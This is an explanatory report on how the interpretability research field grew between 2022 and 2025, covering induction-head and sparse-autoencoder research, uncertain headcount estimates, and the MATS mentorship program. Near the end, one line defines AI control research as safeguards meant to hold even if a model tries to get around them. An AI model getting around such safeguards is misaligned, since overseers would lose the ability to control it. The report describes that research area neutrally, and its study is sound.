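# Growth of the interpretability research workforce, 2022–2025: training programs, grants and lab hiring

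## What is interpretability research, and who was doing it in 2022?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. It is needed because nobody writes a language model's billions of numbers by hand. Engineers choose the architecture, training text and training procedure, and training then sets the numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that humans specify how such models learn, but not what they learn. Between 2022 and 2025, the field grew from a small group to some hundreds of people through mentorship programs, short courses, philanthropic grants and jobs at AI companies.

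### How a model continues a repeated phrase

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model will tend to continue with "sat on the mat". An interpretability researcher wants to know which parts of the network produce that continuation, and how. The standard answer comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

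A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token's position holds a long list of numbers, and successive layers of the network add to that list. Some of the additions come from attention heads, components that move information from one position to another. Continuing a repeated phrase takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "cat sat on" and later "cat" again. A previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "sat" also holds information about "cat". In a later layer, an induction head matches the second "cat" to that information and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The two heads then predict "on" in the same way, and so on through the phrase.

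The rule works the same way for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues tested for it by giving models a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases could not help. They counted a head as an induction head if it put its attention weight on the token that had followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and made that token more likely as the next output. They also switched off heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times across 34 models, and measured the effect. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Their broader hypothesis was that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models too. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, in that the heads form at the same point in training at which in-context learning suddenly improves.

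*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the switching-off experiment on newer models. Setting every induction head's output to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting patterned strings. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. In the control, switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference. These results are good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the claim about in-context learning in general, because the strings were synthetic.

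*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. For the repeated phrase, the parts were attention heads, the hypothesis was the copying rule, and the test was to remove the heads. Even this famous case is incomplete, because an end-to-end account would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text is repeating (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*).

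### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Attention heads are convenient parts to study because the architecture already defines them. Neurons are much less convenient because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher who labels neurons one by one ends up with many confused labels.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and change the model's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. A circuit is a set of features or components, along with the connections between them, that carries out one part of the computation. The previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a later example, in which a model is asked for the capital of the state containing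 Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

The usual explanation for muddled neurons is superposition: the network encodes *m* features in a space of only *d* dimensions, with *m* much larger than *d*, so the features have to share neurons. (It remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which muddled neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to go round.) A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time, so that people can inspect them. In symbols, it approximates the activity *h(x)* on an input *x* by a sum

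*h(x)* ≈ Σ *αᵢφᵢ*

where each *φᵢ* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature and *αᵢ* is the strength of that feature on this input. "Sparse" means that almost all the *αᵢ* are zero for any given input.

None of this was standard at the start of 2022. Anthropic's interpretability team published its analysis of superposition in September 2022 and its sparse autoencoder paper, on a one-layer model, in October 2023, according to the dated list of papers on its website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team later extracted more than 30 million features from a commercial model, which Amodei thinks is a small fraction of what the model contains.

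### Two communities and one disputed word

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the specific computations a network has learned. Chris Olah, who worked at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered for a decision and were attracting a good deal of criticism at the time. The term first appeared publicly in a series of posts about image-classifying networks that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and switched from images to language in 2021.

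Academics were already doing interpretability research before 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe, writing from the academic side, trace focused studies of what language networks learn about linguistic structure back to 2016. Researchers often used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. This community had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018, and its own track at the main computational linguistics conference by 2020.

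The mechanistic researchers largely continued the goals and methods of an existing field, though many of them did not know it. Their motive and culture were different. Many came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, because they had become convinced that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that understanding it might reduce the danger. Olah's *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for proposals by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the aim as turning trained networks into human-understandable algorithms, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. Until mid-2023 the community shared most of its findings on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider AI safety community opposed publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous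 capabilities. Academics complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing probing.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use the word "mechanistic". The last column below applies each to the older probing work.

| Use of the word | Research it covers | Are academic probing studies in? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network | Only if they also intervene on the network |
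| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that grew up around Olah and AI safety | No, whatever the method |
| Broad cultural | All AI interpretability research | Yes |

Any count of interpretability researchers depends on the definition. Under the narrow cultural use, the field was tiny in early 2022, so almost any later figure looks like rapid growth. Under the broad cultural use, the field already filled one of the most popular workshops in language research, so the same number of newcomers is a much smaller percentage increase. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that academics adopted the word "mechanistic" because that was where the students, funders and attention were, so some of the apparent growth must be people who were already in the field. Specialists still disagree about the boundary. Barez and colleagues require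 an intervention before they call a study mechanistic, while Sharkey and colleagues include plain probes in their review.

### Who was working on it

The most visible group was at Anthropic, which started in May 2021. Its interpretability team published a mathematical framework for small language models in December 2021 and the induction heads paper in March 2022. The second paper lists 26 authors, but the team was smaller than that. Only three people (Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Neel Nanda) are listed as core research contributors. Four more are credited for infrastructure, and Olah is listed as the contact.

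For other organisations the best contemporary guide is a survey by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from August 2022. Its sizes are for whole organisations or whole safety teams, so each is a ceiling on the number of interpretability researchers, and often a very loose one:

- Anthropic had about 35 technical staff, a figure the survey marks with a question mark.
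- Redwood Research, a non-profit, had 12 to 15 research staff, who divided their effort between interpretability and training models to withstand hostile inputs. In autumn 2021 Redwood Research had described itself as having ten people on staff in total.
- OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and DeepMind 20 to 25 people on its alignment teams, with other problems as their listed priorities.
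- Conjecture, a London start-up that announced itself only in April 2022, had about 20 people and interpretability as one of its main lines of work.

The survey took about 75 hours, and its authors called it a best guess. They also acknowledged that they did not know most of the academic work, which is a serious gap because the older branch was entirely at universities. Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion, for example, helped found BlackboxNLP. On the safety side, one of many projects at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had tested whether networks fall into separable modules.

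In late 2022 Conjecture's interpretability team counted five organisations working on mechanistic interpretability (Conjecture and the four above), plus many academics and independent researchers. Much of this interest led back to Olah. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (November 2021) that he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah much of the credit for having championed it in the meantime.

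### Cheap to start, with no standard way in

Much interpretability research needs far less computing power than most research on large AI models, because small models are worth studying for their own sake. Induction heads appear in models with only two layers, and the causal evidence about them was strongest in those models. Christiano was most excited about understanding a tiny part of a network in extreme detail. Researchers were still learning from two-layer models in 2025, when Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues used a simplified one in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* to show that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the length of the text.

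A beginner could therefore get to a real experiment quickly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend hackathon, Nanda told participants to watch a video about the transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), copy a demonstration into an online notebook with a free graphics processor, and pick something from his list of 200 open problems. Nanda and Smith argued elsewhere that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need. Nanda was recruiting for the field when he wrote these guides, but he promised only that people would "maybe" do something useful that weekend. Starting was easier than producing a finding that survives the third step, the test.

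The demonstration used TransformerLens, Nanda's free software library for examining the internals of GPT-style models. In late 2022 its forerunner, EasyTransformer, was still in development, and Conjecture's team described the lack of good tools as a strong barrier to newcomers. Ordinary machine learning libraries help people run models efficiently but do little to help them inspect a model partway through a computation and change something. At the start of 2022 an outsider had Anthropic's published exercises, some very rough video talks, a small library for diagrams, and a written description of the tooling its staff used on large models. Although the computing was cheap from the beginning, the research became less laborious only as the tools improved.

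In early 2022, mechanistic interpretability had few established routes for newcomers. The academic branch of interpretability had supervisors, doctorates and conferences, but mechanistic work mostly happened outside universities, and people who expected powerful AI within a few years did not want to spend those years on a doctorate. Conjecture's team suggested recruiting computational neuroscientists and physicists, but was still asking whether and how the field should grow. MATS, a mentorship program that places newcomers with established AI safety researchers for about three months, had begun in 2021 and was still small. It later became a main route into the field for people from outside machine learning. Other newcomers taught themselves from blog posts, persuaded someone to let them into a Slack group, or got one of the few jobs.

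Over the next four years, training programs, funders and employers created the routes into the field that had been missing. That growth raises two questions. Did having more researchers speed up the publication of findings? And how much did the few laboratories where so many experienced researchers worked determine what everyone else studied?

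## How many people worked on interpretability between 2022 and 2025?

Nobody kept a count of interpretability researchers while the field was growing. Probably a couple of dozen people had full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability at the end of 2022, and somewhere between 100 and 170 did in 2025. Including academics, students and people who spend only part of their time on it gives a larger but much vaguer number. These estimates are based on two forum posts about the wider AI safety field, a few sentences in Anthropic's recruitment posts, and a remark in a podcast.

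### Two counts of the whole AI safety field

Stephen McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated how many people worked on technical AI safety at each of 21 organisations and research groups, and added an "Other" row for everybody else. The total was 277, which he rounded to about 300. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one, and he included research engineers and analysts as researchers.

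He defined AI safety as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. Because this defines the work by its motive, his count comes close to the narrow cultural use of "mechanistic" and mostly leaves out the older academic branch.

McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable: web pages that listed an organisation's researchers, people who worked there, counts of the distinct names on its safety publications, and LinkedIn. He also gave each row a lower and an upper bound. For Anthropic, the most important organisation here, he estimated 15 people, with a range of 5 to 40. It was the only technical row he marked as low confidence. He added up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds to get an overall range of 99 to 558. That range is wider than it needs to be, because it assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction, but the individual estimates are still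 uncertain. The other 2022 estimates of the technical field that he collected ranged from about 100 to about 200 people.

McAleese revised the post after a comment from Thomas Kwa. It had included a row for people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, and Kwa pointed out that four or five of the site's top authors were already counted under their employers. McAleese then looked up six months of the site's authors one by one and replaced the row with "Other", which he put at 80 people and which covered independent researchers, graduate students and participants in programs such as MATS. People who belonged to none of the listed organisations therefore made up more than a quarter of the 2022 total.

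Three years later, McAleese repeated the exercise in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and estimated about 600 technical FTEs, or 604 if the organisations that were still active are added up. He gave no ranges this time. When a reader asked about his method, he said that he looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, its output and who was associated with it, and that the final figure was "an intuitive guess based on this information". Another reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs hackathons, was listed twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. McAleese called it a mistake, and the table now has one row of 30. The correction removed 20 FTEs, more than most of the interpretability organisations on the list have.

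The 2025 total is about twice the 2022 total, partly because the field grew and partly because the later search was better. About 140 of the 604 FTEs counted in 2025 are at organisations that existed by 2022, according to McAleese's founding dates, but had no row in his technical table at the time. However, the 2025 table has no "Other" row, so it leaves out most independent researchers, which makes the increase look smaller.

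One reader suspected this because McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that year was more than 100. The reader thought each new count found people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the 2025 count was probably also too low, by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time and had changed his method for estimating past years. He thereby conceded at least part of the reader's point, because counting more organisations is one way to find people missed earlier.

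### The ten organisations he labelled "Interpretability"

The 2022 post did not sort organisations by research topic, so it contains no figure for interpretability. The 2025 table sorts them by topic and labels ten of them "Interpretability". The last column below shows the 2022 figure assumed for each one in his growth curve, which is discussed later.

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs in 2025 | FTEs assumed for 2022 |
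|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 | 0 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 | 0 |
| David Bau's group (Northeastern University) | 2022 | 12 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 | 0 |
| Max Tegmark's group (MIT) | 2022 | 5 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 | 0 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total (own arithmetic)** | | **122** | **57** |

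The total of 122, which McAleese does not print, is a reasonable starting estimate of the size of the interpretability workforce in 2025, but some errors inflate it and others reduce it.

Each organisation gets only one label, which distorts the interpretability total. Anthropic's 40 is McAleese's guess at all of the company's technical safety staff, so the total includes people on other teams, such as Alignment. McAleese puts Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs under "Misc technical AI safety research", and he told a reader that this includes Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team. That team is therefore counted in the 604 but not in the 122. OpenAI's 15 FTEs are under "LLM safety", so any interpretability researchers among them are also missing from the 122.

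Readers thought the figures for the big companies were low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another was surprised by how few people McAleese had found at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and asked about his criteria. McAleese replied that he had looked at research agendas and publications and counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating the numbers at these fast-growing companies, and that many employees working on safety part of the time could add up to a lot of full-time equivalents.

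McAleese also puts some smaller organisations with interpretability researchers in other categories. The author list of the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many. It has 29 names, and at most 11 gave an affiliation that matches one of the ten organisations. At least five, including Sharkey, were at Apollo Research, which McAleese lists with 19 FTEs under "Evals" (tests of what a model can or will do). Others were at EleutherAI, which he lists under "LLM safety", and FAR AI, which he lists under "Misc". Others were at Harvard, Tel Aviv University and the University of Melbourne, whose groups he doesn't list.

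Universities are the biggest gap. Only two of the ten are academic groups, and McAleese could hardly have found the rest by searching for AI safety organisations, because many academics who study the inside of neural networks don't describe their work as AI safety. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists 27 authors and 17 affiliations, most of them universities, in places such as Edinburgh, Lugano, Haifa and Montreal. Only two of the 17, Anthropic and MIT, match organisations among the ten.

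McAleese probably also overcounted somewhat, having worked partly from team pages, because not everyone on a start-up's team page does research. The figure of 29 FTEs for Goodfire could be several people too high.

### Why his growth curve cannot be used for past years

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also has a graph of technical safety FTEs for every year from 2010 to 2025, with a fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year. Someone who wants to know how many interpretability researchers there were in 2022 or 2023 might reasonably try to read it off the same data. It won't work, because McAleese did not collect data for those years. He took each organisation's size in 2025 and assumed that it had been that size ever since it started. In symbols, the total in year *t* is

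*N(t)* = Σ *sᵢ*, summed over every organisation *i* that existed in year *t*,

where *sᵢ* is the size of organisation *i* now (or, for the three that have closed, a single fixed size). The total can change only when an organisation opens or closes. Hiring has no effect on it.

For the ten interpretability organisations, the formula gives 40 FTEs in 2021, 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 in both 2024 and 2025. This sequence is mostly wrong. It puts 40 people at Anthropic in 2021, the year the company started, although McAleese's own estimate a year later was 15. It shows no growth at Anthropic in 2023, when the company hired ten interpretability researchers. The total jumps in 2024 because six organisations opened that year and the formula assigns them their 2025 staff from the first day.

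A reader who remembered the field in 2015 raised the same problem. The curve showed about 50 people working on AI safety that year, and he would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed that the figure was too high and explained that Google DeepMind was founded in 2010, so the curve included 30 safety researchers there from that year onwards. He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew linearly, though that would be inaccurate for any organisation that grew quickly and then levelled off.

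His 2022 post had done more or less that. There, an organisation that started in year *fᵢ* and had *sᵢ* people in 2022 was assumed to have

*sᵢ* × (*t* − *fᵢ*) / (2022 − *fᵢ*)

people in year *t*. That is kinder to the early years, but it is still an assumption about growth and not a measurement of it. The fitted rate came out at 28 per cent a year, against 21 per cent with the newer method.

The choice makes a large difference to estimates of growth between 2022 and 2025. Under the newer method, adding up the 2025 table for every organisation that existed in 2022 gives 386 technical safety FTEs for that year. McAleese's count in 2022 was 277. His figures therefore support growth of 56 per cent if one starts from 386, or 118 per cent if one starts from 277. The 277 is better because he counted it at the time, but it has the problems described above.

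### Figures from inside the field

Anthropic is the only employer that has published the size of its interpretability team. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024), published in April, put the team at 17 people, ten of whom were hired during 2023. Two months later, Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) reported 18 people and said the team wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers.

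These figures are much more reliable than any in McAleese's table, and they also help estimate the team's size in 2022. If ten of the 17 arrived in 2023 and a few more in early 2024, the team had at most about seven people at the start of 2023, plus anyone who left in the meantime. The growth curve is far off by comparison, since it counts 40 people at Anthropic in every year.

In the April 2024 post, Anthropic's team also estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. The team did not explain how it reached this number or whether it counted doctoral students, and the sentence was part of an appeal for job applicants. The estimate is probably close as a count of dedicated jobs, because five senior people on the largest known team in a small field wrote it, and they would have known most of the other teams personally.

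Nanda gave a higher figure the following year, in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said in passing that the field had "fairly recently grown to a couple of hundred people". The episode's written introduction describes the growth more dramatically, with the field "exploding from a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today". Nanda's own wording is the better one to use. His impression has some value because he runs one of the main teams and has mentored many of the newcomers, but he was remarking on how young the field is and didn't claim to have counted.

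Estimates from people inside the field rose from 50 to about 200 in 15 months. Some of this growth must be real, because six organisations in the table, including Goodfire and Transluce, opened in 2024 and had 57 FTEs between them by 2025. But the field is unlikely to have quadrupled. More likely, Anthropic was counting jobs and Nanda was counting people, including students, MATS fellows and researchers between positions.

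### A range for 2022 and for 2025

The ranges below use two definitions, which roughly follow that difference. The narrow one covers people with a full-time job in mechanistic interpretability, counted in FTEs. The broad one is a headcount of everyone who spends a substantial part of their working time studying the internals of neural networks, including academics, doctoral students, program participants and independent researchers. The ranges are this author's own estimates from the figures above.

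| Definition | Late 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability | 15–30 | 100–170 |
| Broad: everyone who does a substantial amount of interpretability research | 50–200 | 200–500 |

On the narrow count, about 20 people worked on interpretability in 2022. Anthropic's team had about seven. Redwood Research had about 12 researchers and Conjecture about ten, but interpretability was only part of what either group did. A handful more worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere. Working backwards from a later estimate gives a similar total. Anthropic estimated that the field had 50 positions in April 2024. If the rest of the field had grown as fast as Anthropic's team, which went from seven to 17, there would have been about 21 positions at the start of 2023. Both methods use the figure of seven, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the total is right.

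The **narrow estimate for 2025** starts from the 122 FTEs at ten organisations in McAleese's table. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people in mid-2024 and was recruiting at least seven more, so 25 is a sensible low figure for 2025. Using McAleese's 40 as the high figure gives 107 to 122 for the ten organisations. He put some interpretability researchers in other categories, which include 84 FTEs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Apollo Research, FAR AI and EleutherAI. Outsiders don't know what share of those 84 work on interpretability, but if it is between a tenth and a half, they add 8 to 42, bringing the total to 115 to 164. The range in this report's table is slightly wider because some of the start-ups' staff don't do research and most of the inputs are guesses.

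On a broad definition, a reasonable lower estimate for 2025 is Nanda's couple of hundred people. Raising McAleese's count of 122 by 50 to 100 per cent, as one reader thought necessary, gives a similar range of 183 to 244. The upper estimate is less certain. At most 11 of the 29 authors on the review by Sharkey and colleagues worked at the ten organisations. If that share were typical, 122 people at those organisations would mean about 320 in the whole field. But an author list is a poor sample. This one drew on many different groups, which understates the ten organisations' share of the field, and included few people from the older academic branch, which overstates it. A total of 500 seems possible. Counting every academic who has published on explaining neural networks would give a higher number still, but these sources give no upper limit for it.

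The broad estimate for 2022 is the weakest of the four. The lower end assumes the 20 or so people with full-time jobs plus a few dozen academics and independent researchers, which is conservative for a field that already had its own workshop. The upper end comes from Nanda, who thought in 2025 that the field had only recently reached a couple of hundred people. But he was talking about mechanistic interpretability and may well have left out academics who would count under the broad definition.

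Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If one showed an increase, some of it would again be due to relabelling, since Barez and colleagues say that separate research communities are increasingly converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

On the narrow definition, the interpretability workforce grew roughly sixfold, though the ranges allow anything from a little over threefold to about elevenfold. Even the low end exceeds the doubling that McAleese found for technical AI safety as a whole, so interpretability very likely grew faster than the wider field. On the broad definition, the top of the 2022 range and the bottom of the 2025 range are both 200, so the figures don't establish that the workforce doubled. It almost certainly grew, given how many new organisations and programs there were, but the 2022 estimate is too uncertain to support a precise growth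 rate.

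## How did the MATS interpretability streams turn newcomers into researchers?

Many of the people who entered interpretability between 2022 and 2025 came through MATS, a mentorship program divided into streams, each led by one mentor or a team of mentors. Mentors choose their own fellows and usually help shape the projects, while MATS supplies offices, housing and staff who keep the work on schedule. Neel Nanda's stream on mechanistic interpretability is the best documented, and it had a round of training and selection that most streams lacked.

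### One applicant's route through Nanda's stream

In the autumn of 2023, Nanda had applicants do a short piece of research. He asked them to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, and then to show him how far they had got. Other mentors set questions instead. Jessica Rumbelow, for example, asked what an applicant could find out about a model's training data from its outputs alone, and how the answer would change with access to its gradients.

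Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that Nanda admitted 30 people to a five-week online training phase starting on 20 November. In the first three weeks, trainees watched Nanda do research live, attended his lectures, worked on small research challenges (often programming with a partner) and joined reading groups. Three of the four papers on the reading list came from Anthropic, including its first sparse autoencoder paper, which was less than two months old. One discussion group debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful.

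The last two weeks were a research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picked ten of the 30, mainly on their sprint results, and the successful pairs continued their projects. A fellow who arrived in Berkeley on 8 January 2024 therefore already had a collaborator and a project they had worked on together for two weeks. This was a considerable head start on an in-person research phase of only ten weeks.

During those ten weeks, fellows in every stream had the same two deadlines. Halfway through, they submitted a research plan that explained which danger from AI worried them, how their work might reduce it and what they would do next. Former fellows graded the plans. At the end, the current fellows gave ten-minute talks to their peers and to researchers from the area. The typical fellow had about two hours of contact a week with their mentor. Most fellows also met with a research manager, a MATS staff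 member who asked what was holding up the project and passed the answers on to the mentor.

An optional extension followed from April to July, in which fellows worked more independently and tried to turn their projects into publications. Fifty members of the cohort applied, and MATS had accepted 36 by the time Rocket and colleagues wrote, with two applications still pending. About 20 of the 36 went to a shared office in London, a few stayed in Berkeley and the rest worked remotely. Completing every stage of Nanda's stream took about eight months, from the first training session to the end of the extension.

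By August 2025, when Nanda was recruiting for the following winter, the format had hardly changed:

| Stage | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Research task | About 10 hours, at most 16 | About 12 hours, at most 20 |
| Online phase, ending in a two-week sprint | 30 people, 5 weeks | About 32 people, 5 weeks |
| In-person research phase | 10 people, 10 weeks | About 8 people, 12 weeks |
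| Extension | Up to 16 weeks | 3 to 12 months |

Participants' chance of advancing from the online phase to the research phase fell from one in three to about one in four. Nanda warned applicants that some people found the competition very stressful, and that participants would have to organise most of their own learning because he would have more than 30 of them to mentor.

Some people who dropped out at that point still benefited. Nanda says that in the summer 2025 cohort, five people who got no further than the online phase found other MATS mentors through it, and that he helped eight to ten others write papers based on their sprint projects. Rocket and colleagues also thought the training was worthwhile in itself, noting that many people chose to audit it in 2023 with no prospect of a place. Their retrospective lists 14 auditors, none of whom is known to have completed the sprint, so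 they are evidence of demand for the lectures and reading groups but not for the sprint, the part that most resembles research.

### What a supervisor can teach in an hour and a half a week

Nanda explains why this works by dividing research into execution, which is mostly coding and running experiments, and judgements that he calls research taste. Taste includes choosing a good problem, recognizing when a direction is no longer worth pursuing, designing an experiment that can distinguish between two explanations, and knowing when the evidence is strong enough. It takes years to acquire because the feedback is slow and unclear, but very little time to use, so an experienced supervisor can make these judgements for several pairs at once. In the 2025 format, each pair gets a 90-minute check-in each week and does all the execution itself.

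If he is right, this explains how a few mentors could produce many new researchers. It also explains the heavy selection, since the arrangement only works with people who can already run experiments without help.

The evidence that fellows developed their own research taste is weak. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, fellows in all streams rated themselves on ten-point scales at the beginning and end of the research phase. Their average ratings rose by 1.35 points for research taste, 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the main safety research agendas. These were self-assessments with no comparison group, and some fellows rated themselves lower at the end than at the start. People who spend ten weeks doing full-time research would probably feel more capable in any setting.

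Mentoring also varied a great deal. In that cohort, 38 per cent of fellows called it the most valuable part of the program, and half of the rest chose the company of the other fellows. One remote fellow described meetings of 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end, mostly to report progress, with little help in between.

### How new were the newcomers?

MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15 per cent) for winter 2023–24. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. The 63 include the ten people in Nanda's research phase but not the 20 he turned away after training.

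Few of those who got in were complete beginners. About 28 per cent of the cohort had or were studying for a PhD, and another 30 per cent had or were studying for a master's degree. Nanda lists 33 fellows in his four cohorts up to summer 2025. Thirteen were graduate students, recent PhDs or postdocs in machine learning, seven were undergraduates and five were former software engineers. The rest included two quantitative traders, a neuroscientist and a physicist. Many of them lacked experience in mechanistic interpretability, and five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had done almost none before.

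Even that kind of newcomer may have become less common across MATS as a whole. Labenz, introducing *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with the program's co-director Ryan Kidd, says applicants effectively need some tangible research output. MATS's *Can Rager* profiles one such fellow from summer 2024. Rager was a physics graduate who moved into interpretability through ARENA (a short engineering course) and AI Safety Camp. He had already worked on two methods for finding circuits in language models before he started at MATS, so the program came near the end of his transition into the field.

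Choosing among such people is difficult. In 2023, MATS paid for some applicants to take a general programming test. Forty per cent of accepted fellows got a perfect score, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, found over three cohorts that scores on this test predicted admission but bore almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The analysis looks machine-generated, so the result is tentative. It may also be partly because nearly everyone admitted is a good programmer, so the remaining differences in programming skill don't matter much.

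Still, the finding favours Nanda's approach of watching people do research for two weeks before he commits to them. This takes a lot of work, and it suits a mentor who can teach 30 people at a time. In most streams, mentors reviewed written applications and set their own questions or tests until MATS began reviewing applicants centrally in 2026. Nanda still ran his selection separately after that.

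### From 60 fellows to 98

MATS grew steadily after 2022, though its own figures for the early programs don't agree with each other.

| Program | Fellows | Mentors | Interpretability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three, winter 2021–22 to winter 2022–23 | 60–100 in total (own estimate) | No figure | No figure |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | About a fifth of projects (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 44% of fellows |
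| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 35% of fellows (planned) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 23% of fellows |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | No figure |

The estimate in the first row comes from two calculations that give different results. In a 2024 survey, MATS received responses from 72 alumni, which it said was 46 per cent of everyone from the first four programs. That implies about 157 people, and 60 of them were in the fourth program, so the first three had about 97. But in a recruitment post for summer 2026, MATS put the total for four years at 446 fellows, and subtracting the cohorts from summer 2023 onwards leaves only 58 for the first three programs. The survey may also have gone to people who had completed only a training phase, or the later total may count each person once even if they came back for a second program.

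The number of mentors in the winter 2023–24 program is slightly uncertain. MATS's summary, *Winter 2024*, gives 20, but Rocket and colleagues list 23 by name in their retrospective.

The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows, from 15 in summer 2023 to 57 two years later. More researchers wanted to supervise than MATS could use. For winter 2024–25, it had 87 prospective mentors, who asked for a total of 223 fellows. For summer 2025, MATS reports 115 prospective mentors. Rocket and colleagues had described mentor time as the limiting constraint about a year earlier, but by 2025 the program was turning away half the mentors who applied.

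### Too much interpretability

Interpretability took up an unusually large part of the winter 2023–24 program, and three different percentages for it are in circulation. They measure different things:

- 44 per cent of fellows did research on interpretability. This figure comes from Kidd, in the discussion below the retrospective, and works out at about 28 people.
- 52 per cent of the talks at the end of the program featured interpretability of some kind.
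- 37 per cent of the talks featured mechanistic interpretability, the narrower category.

The 44 per cent figure is the right one for counting people. The share of talks could be higher because a talk can feature interpretability even when it isn't the fellow's main subject, and because a pair working together may give only one talk. The gap between 52 and 37 per cent reflects work on a network's internals that MATS did not class as mechanistic. None of the three figures measures the field as a whole.

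Rocket and colleagues judged that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented. They planned to reduce its share of the next program and add more work on evaluations, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't easily check) and control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them).

The concern stems from how MATS selects mentors, which is to back a variety of research bets in case some fail. MATS was also big enough to alter the field by accident, since it had about 60 fellows in a program and estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers in the world. It was much larger relative to interpretability, where it had just trained about 28 researchers in a single winter and Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time mechanistic interpretability jobs. Ten of those 28 researchers were in Nanda's stream.

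Some readers wanted a bigger change. Akash, who works on AI policy, argued in the same discussion that the fellows' interests reflected MATS's own choices, since it chose the mentors and they chose the fellows. Akash thought the result gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. Kidd replied that MATS had approached 25 governance and policy researchers for the next two programs and seven had expressed interest. Both points can be true, since a program that relies on volunteers can turn away mentors in a crowded subject and still find too few in a neglected one.

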